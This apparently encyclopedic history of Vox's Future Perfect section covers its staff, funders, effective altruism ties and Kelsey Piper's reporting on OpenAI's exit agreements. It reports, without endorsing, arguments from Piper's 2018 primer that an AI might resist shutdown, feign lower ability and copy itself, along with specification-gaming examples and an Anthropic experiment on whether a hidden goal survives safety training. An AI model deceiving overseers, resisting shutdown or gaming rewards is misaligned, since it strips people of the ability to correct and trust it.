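# Editors and staff of Vox's Future Perfect, 2018 to 2025

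## The founding team and its first AI coverage, 2018 to 2021

Future Perfect is a section of Vox, a general US site that specialises in explaining the news. Ezra Klein and Matt Yglesias, two well-known liberal commentators, founded Vox, and about 90 people worked in its newsroom by early 2021, according to TheWrap's *Vox Names Swati Sharma Editor in Chief*. Future Perfect opened on 15 October 2018 with a podcast and a newsletter. Its writers choose their subjects with the help of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The movement focuses mainly on global health and poverty, animal welfare, and global catastrophes. Global catastrophes include existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and many effective altruists consider advanced AI one of the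 main sources of existential risk. Because of this influence, Vox was regularly covering AI catastrophe four years before ChatGPT was released.

The idea grew out of an old argument between Klein and Dylan Matthews, a Vox reporter who had worked with him at The Washington Post. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, told the story in *Future Perfect: a year of coverage*, a talk that the EA Forum's *Future Perfect* page dates to 19 October 2019. When the two men were covering Senate procedure, Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important. Klein would reply that if they covered what was really important, they would never write about anything but malaria. Diseases that kill steadily, factory farming, and dangers that may be decades away seldom produce new events to report. Matthews and Klein wanted a section where the lack of a new event would not count against a story.

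### The launch and the Rockefeller grant

The Rockefeller Foundation supplied $380,000 over 14 months, as Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) reported on launch day. Matt Herrick, the foundation's spokesman, said that lifting large numbers of people out of poverty would take bold ideas and new donors willing to bet on them, and that the public had an interest in journalism about the results. He did not mention AI. The foundation also did not steer the section towards or away from it. Piper said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), that Rockefeller gave very little editorial direction and mainly wanted room for coverage outside the news cycle.

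Matthews and Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, led the section. *Future Perfect, explained* (2018), its mission statement, lists Matthews as lead writer. Piper and Abby Higgins joined him as writers, Byrd Pinkerton produced the podcast, and Sammy Fries, the engagement manager, coordinated the newsletter. Before joining Vox in September 2018, Piper had founded Stanford Effective Altruism as a student and then run the writing team at Triplebyte, a tech recruiting company, according to the EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper* page.

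Piper said the grant paid for a few new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Matthews leave the politics beat to work on Future Perfect full time. Rockefeller did not renew the grant. Piper said the foundation was not especially unhappy, but that the project had been a stretch from what it normally funds. Other donors took over. The EA Forum page lists James McClave for 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators for 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023.

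The grants affected which stories the section ran because they freed it from the page-view targets that many Vox departments had. Asked at the 2019 talk what would have happened without the grants, Piper said that Vox had planned to keep the writers anyway, but that they would probably have dropped some of the stories that drew few readers and written more about AI and plant-based meat. So AI coverage would probably have drawn enough readers to continue without the grants, which mattered most for subjects like global development.

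### Changes in the team

In the interview that 80,000 Hours published on 27 February 2019, Piper said that only she and Matthews were then writing for the section, so Higgins had stopped within about four months of the launch. The exact date and the reason are unclear.

In the same conversation Piper announced a replacement of sorts, Sigal Samuel, who had just left The Atlantic and would start "on Monday". Samuel had been The Atlantic's religion editor. The recording preceded publication, so she must have started by 4 March 2019.

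It is harder to establish who edited the section before Bryan Walsh, who joined as Future Perfect editor in 2021, according to Vox (2023). Ventura is the most likely candidate for at least part of that period. When the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) appointed him editor-in-chief, it said he had helped launch Future Perfect and had managed and edited writers at Vox from 2018 onwards. But that description covers several teams, and Piper did not name her editor when she mentioned him in early 2019. On most days she sent him about three story ideas, and he picked the one or two he liked best.

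Mediaite's *Atlantic Managing Editor Joins Vox as Editor-in-Chief* reports that Klein, who was also part of the original argument, announced in November 2020 that he was leaving Vox, and went to The New York Times as a columnist and podcast host. Matthews stayed. In September and again in November 2021, the EA Forum page listed the team as Matthews, Piper, Samuel and Kenny Torrella. Torrella must have joined after October 2019, when Piper counted three writers. The list names no editor, so it is better evidence of who was writing than of who was in charge.

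### Piper's 2018 primer on AI risk

Piper's *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018) appeared on 2 November, less than three weeks after the launch. *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018) followed on 21 December. It was a fuller treatment, a long introduction for readers who had never heard of the idea or knew it only from science fiction. She organized it as nine questions, from what AI is to how worried people should be. The format suited Vox, where, as she told Wiblin and Harris, writers try to guess what the reader will wonder next and then answer it.

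The argument starts from the difference between what people tell a system to do and what they want it to do. A program rewarded for a high score in a video game will tamper with the score if it finds a way. Piper took other cases from a list by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI company. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump and measured how high their feet rose. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips.

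This is funny in weak systems. To explain why it might be dangerous in more capable ones, Piper turned to "The Basic AI Drives", a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power and resources, and a machine can reach almost no goal once it is switched off. A capable enough system would therefore tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if nobody had programmed it to and its only goal was to win at chess. Piper's extreme example is a system that must estimate some number with high confidence. It calculates that it could do better with all the world's computers, and it kills everyone to get them, without any malice.

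Piper devoted a separate question to the obvious reply, that people could switch the system off. She argued that a system that expected this would try not to alarm anyone, perhaps by pretending to be less able than it was, and that one with internet access could copy itself elsewhere. Precautions by one careful laboratory would not be enough either, she argued, because the world would still depend on the least careful one.

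She argued that nobody could safely assume any of this was far off, though she did not predict a date. Lack of computing power had held the field back for most of its history, and the price of computing was still falling, by an estimated factor of ten each decade. An AI good only at building AI might also build a better successor, which could then build a better one.

Piper included the views of some sceptics. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had written that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought the fear misplaced but still wanted people to work on safety. Piper cited LeCun's position to suggest that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. She concluded only that safety research should start now, which LeCun could accept. She cited an estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full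 time on technical AI safety.

The primer's main strength is that this conclusion holds up even for a reader who finds the extinction scenario improbable. The evidence for the scenario itself was thinner. By 2018 researchers had made relevant observations mostly in games and simulations, and the rest was reasoning about machines that did not exist. Piper also claimed too much when she wrote that most experts in AI thought it a much larger extinction risk than climate change. She supported this with the opinion of people who study existential risks, a far smaller group whose members chose the field because such risks worried them.

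On 10 November 2020, the EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings on effective altruism, added a link to the article in its chapter on risks from AI, where it directly follows the chapter's introduction. Piper had written the article to explain the movement's ideas to outsiders, and it was now also used to teach newcomers to the movement.

### Samuel's different idea of AI risk

Samuel's approach to AI differed from Piper's. Her Vox biography, which WPR's *Sigal Samuel* page reproduces, lists her subjects as AI, neuroscience, ethics, and the meeting of technology and religion. The difference is clearest in her best-known AI piece of 2019 from outside the section, *10 things we should all demand from Big Tech right now* (2019), which ran in The Highlight, another part of Vox. Samuel opened with a recruiting algorithm that favoured men's résumés and a courtroom algorithm that rated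 a black teenager high risk but rated a white man who had stolen something of similar value low risk. She then asked ten experts to name one protection each that the law should guarantee. Their list, which Bond's *Internet Trends 2019* (2019) reprinted for investors, included transparency, consent, freedom from bias and a right to redress.

Samuel used the phrase "AI risk" for exactly these things. In Piper's primer the same subject is the possible end of the human species.

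Piper's and Samuel's accounts were compatible. Piper also mentioned biased predictions about reoffending, and reported the view of Rosie Campbell, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, that such failures are small-scale versions of the larger danger, because in both cases a system does what its makers specified rather than what they meant. But that account treated bias chiefly as a symptom of this broader problem, while Samuel saw it as a wrong in itself, done to identifiable people, which laws could address without anyone settling whether machines will one day outthink their makers.

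Samuel also wrote about AI and faith for Future Perfect. One article was about Mindar, a robot that preaches at a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto. Robophilosophy's *Robot Priests can Perform your Funeral* dates it to 9 September 2019. Mindar recited a fixed sermon, but its makers hoped to add machine learning so that it could respond to worshippers' own troubles. Samuel wondered what would happen to moral thinking if people took advice from machines that had learned from past decisions. She also wondered whether a robot could notice, as a priest who knew the person might, that someone asking about a job was really depressed. A publication that ranked AI stories strictly by the number of lives at stake would probably not have covered the subject.

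### Piper's account of the first year

Piper's October 2019 talk at an effective altruism conference is the fullest description of how the section worked in this period. Three writers covered everything. She said the pace was three to four articles a week, sometimes five. She probably meant the pace for each writer, since she was comparing herself with individual Vox reporters and had said in February 2019 that she wrote about four a week.

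Readership varied widely by subject. One of her articles, on the backlash against plant-based meat, reached 2.5 million people in a few days, while pieces on global development rarely reached far beyond about 10,000 loyal readers. She said that AI "does pretty well" but didn't give a figure.

She was less sure that the attention did any good. Earlier in the year she had suggested to Wiblin and Harris that wide coverage could help by making AI safety a respectable career. People who decide to work on it have to explain the choice to family and friends, and it matters whether those people have read about the problem and approve, or think the person has joined an apocalyptic cult from Silicon Valley.

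By October Piper was also describing how coverage could backfire. She distinguished two stories the public might absorb about AI. The simple one is that tech companies will probably do something stupid and governments should regulate them before they do. In the more complex one, anybody who builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a charity, will run into very hard technical problems, and the result may be bad even under rules that look cautious. If journalists spread the first story and the second turned out to be true, they might have used up public goodwill on the wrong remedy. The worry was speculative, and she offered no evidence of what readers had taken from her articles. Her primer, at least, was closer to the second story, since most of it explains why the technical problem is hard and politics comes in late.

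### Independence from effective altruism

Piper asked the same audience to write to her when an AI article seemed likely to do harm. These readers belonged to a movement that the section had to cover, and Piper belonged to it too. "I'm an effective altruist, Dylan's an effective altruist, Ezra's an effective altruist," she told them.

She nevertheless maintained that Future Perfect was not a project of the movement. She compared its writers to sports reporters, who assume that readers care about sport but don't work for a team. Future Perfect's writers likewise assumed that readers cared about the world's most important questions. Vox had kept effective altruism out of the section's name, which left the journalists free and meant the movement did not have to answer for their mistakes. She thought the section would probably refuse money from the Centre for Effective Altruism or from Open Philanthropy,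 a large grantmaker with roots in the movement, because readers, and possibly the writers themselves, might then doubt that the writers could say what they liked. She also said Future Perfect would report it in detail if GiveWell, the charity evaluator it recommended to donors, were spending their money on yachts.

These arguments deal well with the danger that an organisation might pressure the writers. They do less about a shared outlook, which can influence coverage without any pressure. Piper had told Wiblin and Harris that she joined Vox for effective altruist reasons and looked for story ideas on the movement's forums. She added that she was not sure a newspaper's AI desk would do anything good without hiring people from that background. She saw the background as expertise, and in 2018 she had a point, since few other reporters knew the arguments about AI risk at all. It also meant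 that the person explaining those arguments to the public had already accepted them. She was open about this, disclosing in the primer that she donated in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose work on AI safety it describes.

The funding policy was narrower than it may have sounded. Animal Charity Evaluators, which began donating in 2020, evaluates animal charities much as GiveWell evaluates charities that help people, and Piper had used its staff as sources for an article on animal advocacy. There is no sign that the group influenced any story, and it did not work on AI.

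In its advertisement for three fellows for October 2021, Vox Media openly described Future Perfect as "inspired and informed by effective altruism". It asked for familiarity with the movement's ideas, among other subjects, and listed the movement's conference, EA Global, as one a fellow might attend for work.

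## Bryan Walsh's editorship and the larger team, 2021 to 2024

Bryan Walsh became editor of Future Perfect in late 2021, probably in November or December. Some accounts give 2022, but Vox gave the year as 2021 when it promoted him in May 2023, and the other evidence is consistent with that. The November 2021 version of the EA Forum page lists four writers but not Walsh, and the December version includes him. Ahmed (2021) reported on 13 December, in *Axios correspondent Walsh departs*, that he had left his previous job.

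Walsh came from general news. He had spent 15 years at Time, first as a foreign correspondent in Hong Kong and Tokyo, then covering climate and the environment from New York, and finally as international editor. He then co-founded and edited OneZero, a science and technology publication owned by the blogging platform Medium. At Axios, a US news site, he wrote a twice-weekly newsletter about the future, covering subjects such as AI, biotechnology, work and warfare. His 2019 book, *End Times*, is about existential risks, including AI. He left Vox in 2026 for Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy (Roush, 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*).

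The new editor already knew the arguments about AI catastrophe, but he was not an effective altruist. Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (December 2022) that he belonged to the movement but that his editor and most of the staff did not. In 2019 Piper had counted herself, Matthews and Klein as members. Even so, Matthews said the staff still applied the movement's usual test, which favours problems that are important, that others neglect, and that people can do something about.

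### Fellows and new editors

The section grew from four people in November 2021 to eight in December, when Walsh and three fellows joined, and to nine by August 2022. The plan to hire the fellows predated Walsh's appointment. Kelsey Piper (2021) had invited applications in July in *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring*, writing that the section was hiring a lot of new people. Swati Sharma, Vox's editor-in-chief, was therefore only partly right when she later credited Walsh with expanding the team.

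The money came from the BEMC Foundation, a private foundation run by Emily Berger and James McClave. McClave had donated to the section in 2020. Vox announced in December 2021 that the foundation's grant paid for three more fellowships, doubling that year's class to six. GrantExec's *Bemc Foundation* records a payment of $611,527 for the section's operations, and Grantable's *Bemc Foundation* dates giving of that size to 2021.

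The number of articles did not grow in proportion to the staff. Piper told applicants that the section had moved to a slower model that put quality first. She now pitched four or five ideas a week and worked on one or two of them, usually doing three to five interviews per story. In 2019, the pace had been three or four finished articles a week.

Vox created none of the new posts specifically for AI. In its advertisement for the fellowships, Vox Media asked for familiarity with "climate change, pandemics, and other catastrophic threats to humanity", which could include AI. Piper gave AI more prominence in her own invitation. She put the case for catastrophic AI risk first in her list of the stories she was proudest of, and fellows could take up any subject on that list.

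Of the three fellows, Muizz Akhtar had edited papers on public health, education and poverty in China at a Stanford research centre, and had campaigned for public health legislation in Texas. Siobhan McDonough had worked in Delhi and Lusaka for IDinsight, which advises development programmes on data. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg had trained as an intensive care nurse in Canada. She had discovered effective altruism through LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common subject, and had then worked in operations and finance at the Centre for Effective Altruism. She probably knew the most about AI risk of the three when she started, though the fellows' backgrounds are weak evidence of what they went on to write. Vox's technology fellow, Neel Dhanesha, joined Recode, its technology section, rather than Future Perfect.

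The larger team's first big project was Pandemic-Proof. According to the EA Forum, Future Perfect launched the series in April 2022 to cover what governments and others could do to prepare for future pandemics.

Izzie Ramirez became deputy editor in May 2022. She managed the fellows and ran the newsletter (Vox, 2022). She had been managing editor of Spoon University, a food publication, and had worked at ABC News, according to Talking Biz News. The job gave her some say over what the fellows wrote, including anything on AI, but she had no subject beat of her own.

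Marina Bolotnikova's job was closer to a beat. Vox hired her as a staff editor to commission more freelance work and help the section's other editors and writers, with a special focus on animal welfare and factory farming, according to the announcement carried by Talking Biz News. The announcement also praises Vox's coverage of the midterm elections, which dates it to late 2022. Her arrival strengthened coverage of a subject that Kenny Torrella already wrote about. Just before ChatGPT's release, then, the section had added people mainly in health, development and animal welfare, and its AI coverage still depended on writers who had been there before Walsh.

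### The Bankman-Fried grant

In August 2022 Future Perfect accepted $200,000 from Building a Stronger Future, Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation, for a reporting project planned for 2023. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. A Vox Media spokeswoman described the project's subject as climate change, global poverty and other social challenges, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022). Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* describes it as technological and innovation bottlenecks that hold back human progress. Both descriptions could fit one project, and neither mentions AI.

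FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud the next month. Vox paused the project after spending $14,000. A spokesperson told Defector that Future Perfect would hand over the balance "if and when a restitution fund is created" (*Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*). ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom funded by the same foundation, said on 20 December that it would return the $1.6 million it had received (ProPublica 2022). It is unclear whether Vox eventually paid over its remaining $186,000.

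The grant had no visible effect on staffing. It arrived after BEMC had paid for the fellows and Ramirez had joined, and the project it was meant to support had barely begun. There is no sign that Vox cut a job when the money stopped.

Under the terms Matthews described in his December article, Future Perfect owned whatever it produced and kept its editorial independence, as it did with all its grants. He wished the section had not taken the money, which had damaged its reputation without helping its reporting. But he did not think the decision was wrong given what was known in August. US newsroom employment had fallen by 26 percent between 2008 and 2020, Vox needed revenue like everyone else, and there was little reason to suspect that the money was stolen.

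Chris Roush, then dean of communications at Quinnipiac University, argued that news organisations should have checked more carefully before taking money from such a volatile and opaque industry. Matthews's own record lends this some support. In the month of the grant, he had written that it was "morally questionable" for FTX to use celebrity advertising to draw ordinary people into crypto. Matthews replied that a business can be silly and still make real profits, which is true but a weak reason for not checking more carefully.

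The August criticism and Piper's interview with Bankman-Fried that November also count against the idea that the grant bought friendly coverage. The interview damaged him considerably, and Future Perfect published it while still holding his foundation's money. Even Defector, which was scathing about the arrangement, did not allege that the grant had bought coverage. It objected that newsrooms had come to depend on rich patrons at all.

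The grant also fits badly with Piper's expectation in 2019 that the section would turn down Open Philanthropy's money. Bankman-Fried's funding gave readers as much reason to doubt the section's independence as Open Philanthropy's would have, and Matthews had covered his giving at length that year.

Bankman-Fried had funded work on existential risk, but after the scandal Matthews still defended longtermism, at least as its donors practised it. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future should be a leading moral priority. Matthews pointed out that most of the donors' money went to preventing specific disasters such as pandemics or AI accidents, and that nobody needs a theory about trillions of future people to think human extinction would be bad. He instead blamed the movement's culture, including its habit of treating philosophers' thought experiments as plans. He advised talking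 less about the far future and more about particular dangers. Much of the section's later AI coverage fits that advice, though its writers may have been moving in that direction anyway.

### The May 2023 reorganisation

Vox promoted Walsh to editorial director, in charge of Future Perfect and the technology, climate and world teams. Ahmed (2023) reported the change on 11 May in *Walsh and Estes take on new editorial roles at Vox*. Adam Clark Estes, who had joined Vox in 2020 and edited Recode, became a senior editor under Walsh and managed technology and climate coverage day to day.

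Until then, Recode had covered AI as part of the technology business, while Future Perfect had covered it as a danger and a moral problem. Walsh, who had written a book about the end of the world, was now responsible for both. The documented change was to reporting lines; the announcement does not mention AI or move any writer, and the people known to have covered AI for Future Perfect were already there. Having one editor over both teams could also have moved AI stories from one to the other, or led the technology reporters to take catastrophic risk more seriously, but neither effect is documented.

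The timing also makes an effect harder to identify. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than six months earlier, and AI coverage grew at practically every news organisation. Vox would have run more AI stories in 2023 under any editor. AI's growing prominence may even have contributed to the promotions. Sharma explained them partly by calling technology one of the biggest forces in society, and in May 2023 nearly all readers would have taken that to mean AI. Separating Walsh's effect from ChatGPT's would require comparing Vox with similar newsrooms that kept their old structure, and no such comparison seems to exist.

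### Matthews and Walsh on AI

Most noticeably, Matthews, who was better known for writing about poverty, philanthropy and policy, reported on AI at length. On 17 July 2023 he published *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, a profile of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It opens in a San Francisco conference room, where the researcher Evan Hubinger is telling colleagues about an AI that he wants to lie to them.

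Hubinger was trying to build a version of Claude with two goals: being helpful and using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He then wanted to see whether the company's ordinary training would remove the second goal. That training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If the goal survived, that would be evidence that a model could keep its real aims through standard safety training.

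Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned that the training might work. Hubinger agreed, but told him that such a result would be hard to interpret, according to *Anthropic Observations*, a commentary that summarises the profile. Success could mean either that training reliably removes deception or that the researchers had built a model that was bad at deceiving, and a better deceiver would have survived the training.

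Piper had no evidence of this kind for her 2018 primer. Five years later, Matthews could watch researchers design a test of the danger on a commercial product. This made the journalism about AI risk stronger, more because of what laboratories were now doing than because of any change at Vox.

In August 2023 Matthews followed the profile with a survey of the AI policies under discussion in the United States. As a former congressional reporter, he was familiar with this kind of subject, and the survey dealt more with politics than Piper's primer had.

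By April 2024 Vox was using its AI coverage to recruit paying members. In a letter to readers, Walsh introduced himself as the editor of Future Perfect and called AI part of the future "for better and for worse". He praised Vox's recent stories for explaining AI's effects on many issues and connecting them to readers' lives. He presented the stories as the work of Vox as a whole, which suggests that AI was no longer mainly one section's subject. But the letter was meant to raise money, so it is better evidence of what Walsh thought would appeal to readers than of who was writing the stories.

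### A donor with a stake in AI

Matthews's profile of Anthropic also raises a question about McClave, the section's largest known donor of these years, who invested in the company in 2021 and 2022. Tolan (2024) reported those investments for CNN in *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group*. Bankman-Fried had also invested in Anthropic. By March 2024, according to Tolan, the BEMC Foundation had given Future Perfect about $2.5 million, more than twelve times the Bankman-Fried grant.

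In an article on the politics of AI companies, Vox disclosed that BEMC partly funds Future Perfect and that the foundation's major funder was an early investor in Anthropic. It said the funders have no editorial input, and there is no evidence that they influenced a story. Still, this conflict of interest bears more directly on AI coverage than the Bankman-Fried grant did, because the donor stood to gain from the success of a company the section covered.

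BEMC gave another $2,418,054 in 2024. According to the grant's description, which Grantable reproduces from tax filings, the section expanded its coverage of AI safety, public health, animal welfare, economic development and policymaking that year. This is the most direct statement that AI coverage grew while Walsh was in charge. But it gives no article counts, and because it describes growth in nearly every subject Future Perfect covers, it doesn't show that AI's share of the coverage increased.

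## Kelsey Piper's AI reporting and her move to The Argument, 2022 to 2025

Kelsey Piper's most consequential AI story for Future Perfect, published in May 2024, was about OpenAI's employment contracts. She revealed that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had been telling departing employees they could lose pay they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, unless they promised never to criticise it. Within a week OpenAI withdrew the threat and began releasing people from the promise. Piper was by then a senior writer, according to her Vox author page, and also wrote the section's newsletter, where a version of her first story on the contracts originally ran.

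### The exit agreements and why they stayed secret

In the middle of that month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the superalignment team, which worked on the dangers of AI systems far more capable than people. Sutskever, also a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a friendly message. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", then explained a few days later that he feared the company had moved away from a culture of safety. Other former employees kept quiet, and outsiders began to wonder whether OpenAI had forced the two men out or was hiding a dangerous project.

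Piper gave a simpler explanation for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on 17 May 2024. She had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It included a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and a non-disclosure clause so broad that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity.

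Equity is a stake in the company, and at start-ups like OpenAI it can be worth far more than a salary. Employees earn it gradually and normally regard each portion as theirs once it has vested. OpenAI was therefore asking departing staff to stay silent in return for keeping equity they thought they already owned.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written after the story broke, points out that the secrecy clause also stopped people who had signed from warning colleagues, so many people still working at OpenAI had no idea what terms they would face when they left. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the few who could talk, because he had refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people. He confirmed publicly that refusing to sign had meant giving up what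 would probably have been a huge sum.

OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions before publication. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

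Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day and acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that he had not known about it but should have.

### The leaked documents

In her second story, which Vox published on 22 May, Piper checked that last claim against hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They included the incorporation papers of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity, under which former employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Signing such a release normally means giving up legal claims against an employer, but OpenAI's version also contained the lifetime ban on criticism.

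Former employees often had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. One person asked for another week and was reminded that the deadline was seven days. A second asked for two more weeks, and a company representative answered that not signing could affect the person's equity, that this was true for everyone, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law about that. One, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

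Most people gave in. When one person held out and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity. It told him instead that, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company's staff can turn equity into cash. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so exclusion would have left him with valuable equity and no ordinary way to sell it. It would also have let Altman say truthfully that the company had never taken back anyone's equity.

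Piper asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked. This did not answer her question, because the man's problem was that he had refused to sign, not where he worked.

The signatures were the most damaging part of the story. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, which also gave the company sole discretion over who could join a tender offer.

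Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew about the threat. Piper wrote more cautiously that they complicated the executives' claims, which fits the evidence better. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, so a signature cannot prove what Altman knew, though it does make him responsible for the terms. It is harder to believe that three senior executives all overlooked such an unusual clause in papers they had signed.

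### What OpenAI changed

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on the day of the second story, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most of the people already bound by one. It did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

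Some people doubted that the release was as wide as it sounded. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* notes how few former employees had publicly confirmed being free to speak. Piper, commenting on the post, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the announcement all later told her they were free, and she thought most people preferred to stay out of a public dispute.

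OpenAI was slower to change its rules on selling equity, and it changed them less. Piper had called on the company to promise never to exclude people from a sale for refusing to sign a document or for criticising it. In June OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could take part in sales equally. In at least two earlier sales, former employees could sell only up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio. OpenAI also withdrew a clause that some feared would let it buy back people's shares against their will.

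Current and former employees still did not get equal terms when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock that December. Every eligible current employee could sell the full $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*.

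The effect of Piper's Vox story is easier to trace than that of most journalism about AI. If Kwon's account is right, OpenAI had already noticed the equity clause and might have rewritten its exit papers anyway. But there is no sign that it planned to release people who had already signed, and Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the story appeared.

In June, after the stories, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from raising concerns about risk, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* OpenAI had given up its non-disparagement agreements, which protect a company's reputation, but not its confidentiality agreements, which protect its information.

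### What Piper brought to the story

Piper's background probably helped her, but this is an inference because she kept most of her sources anonymous. By 2024 she had been writing about AI risk for more than five years. She had interviewed Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman in 2019, when few reporters took OpenAI's ambitions seriously. In the first story, she quoted promises both men had made in that interview. She also belonged to the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the small field of AI safety research. Former employees who feared retaliation had reason to prefer a journalist who already understood why they were worried.

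Her earlier job at Triplebyte, the tech recruiting company, may have mattered just as much. In a note on how she reported the second story, she recalled being surprised to read that an employee's only reward for signing was to keep equity that had already vested. She knew that many people in tech regard vested equity as nearly sacred. A reporter who knew AI safety well but not start-up pay could have missed why this term was unusual.

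Izzie Ramirez, the deputy editor, helped Piper with the documents, and Vox published the key ones so that readers could check them. When Piper found Altman's name three times on the signature page of the incorporation papers, she messaged her boss on a Sunday night to ask for a call.

Piper's sympathy with AI safety researchers is also a reason to read her more critically. In the first story she said she was among those who "care deeply" about AI going well, and she treated Sutskever and Leike's presence at OpenAI as the best evidence of its good intentions. James McClave, a donor to the section, also had a stake in Anthropic, which could benefit if OpenAI's reputation suffered. But her central claims hold up even if readers don't trust Piper or her funders, because the evidence is OpenAI's own paperwork and provisions that the company admitted and then withdrew.

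### Explanation and opinion

Piper's 2018 primer on AI risk was an explainer, and so was part of her first OpenAI story. After reporting the news about the contracts, she explained what AGI is, why OpenAI wants to build it, and how a nonprofit came to control a company with investors. She then asked whether OpenAI was a medium-sized tech company with a chatty assistant or "a trillion-dollar effort to create an AI god", and argued that a company with the second ambition could not reasonably silence the people who knew most about it.

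The first story mixes what Piper had seen with what she concluded, so readers have to separate the two. For example, she wrote that the two resignations "almost certainly" meant that OpenAI's interest in safety work had changed. This prediction looked better a week later, when Bloomberg reported that the superalignment team no longer existed, though a company can close one team and continue the work elsewhere. The second story separates evidence from opinion more clearly, presenting the documents first and most of her judgments near the end.

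In February 2025, Piper discussed the politics of AI and its likely effect on office jobs with the libertarian magazine Reason, which published the interview as *Kelsey Piper: A Reasonable Approach to AI* (2025). The interview followed a speech in which Vice President JD Vance turned US policy away from guardrails and towards deregulation. When Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, Piper said the purchase wasn't going to happen, according to Improve the News, a site that collects commentators' claims.

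### Leaving Vox

Piper was still a senior writer at Future Perfect when she recorded the Reason interview on 13 February 2025. She had left by 17 August, when Tani (2025) reported in *The left gets a new publication*, an article for the news site Semafor, that a new outlet called The Argument had hired her as a staff writer. Tani described her as a former contributing editor of Future Perfect.

So Piper's title changed at least once between those dates. Contributing editors usually have a looser connection to a publication than staff writers do, which suggests that she gave up her full-time post before she left Vox entirely. The exact dates are unclear, as is whether anything at Vox prompted the change.

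On the Complex Systems podcast episode *Prestige media, new media, and the US government, with Kelsey Piper*, Piper explained why she joined The Argument. Its founder, Jerusalem Demsas, a former Vox colleague she had long admired, put the idea to her in the spring of 2025. Both women were unhappy with the direction of the country and had been asking what they could have done differently over the previous five to ten years. Piper decided she should have defended liberal principles more loudly. She thought this was hard to do alone, because a writer who offends her own professional circle can face a hundred angry people at once. She thought it was easier in a group whose members defend one another against unfair attacks even when they disagree.

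She also liked the economics of Substack, the newsletter platform where The Argument publishes. A fairly small number of paying readers can support a writer there, so she would not have to convince an editor at a prestigious newspaper that a subject was worth covering. None of these reasons had much to do with AI.

### The Argument and its backers

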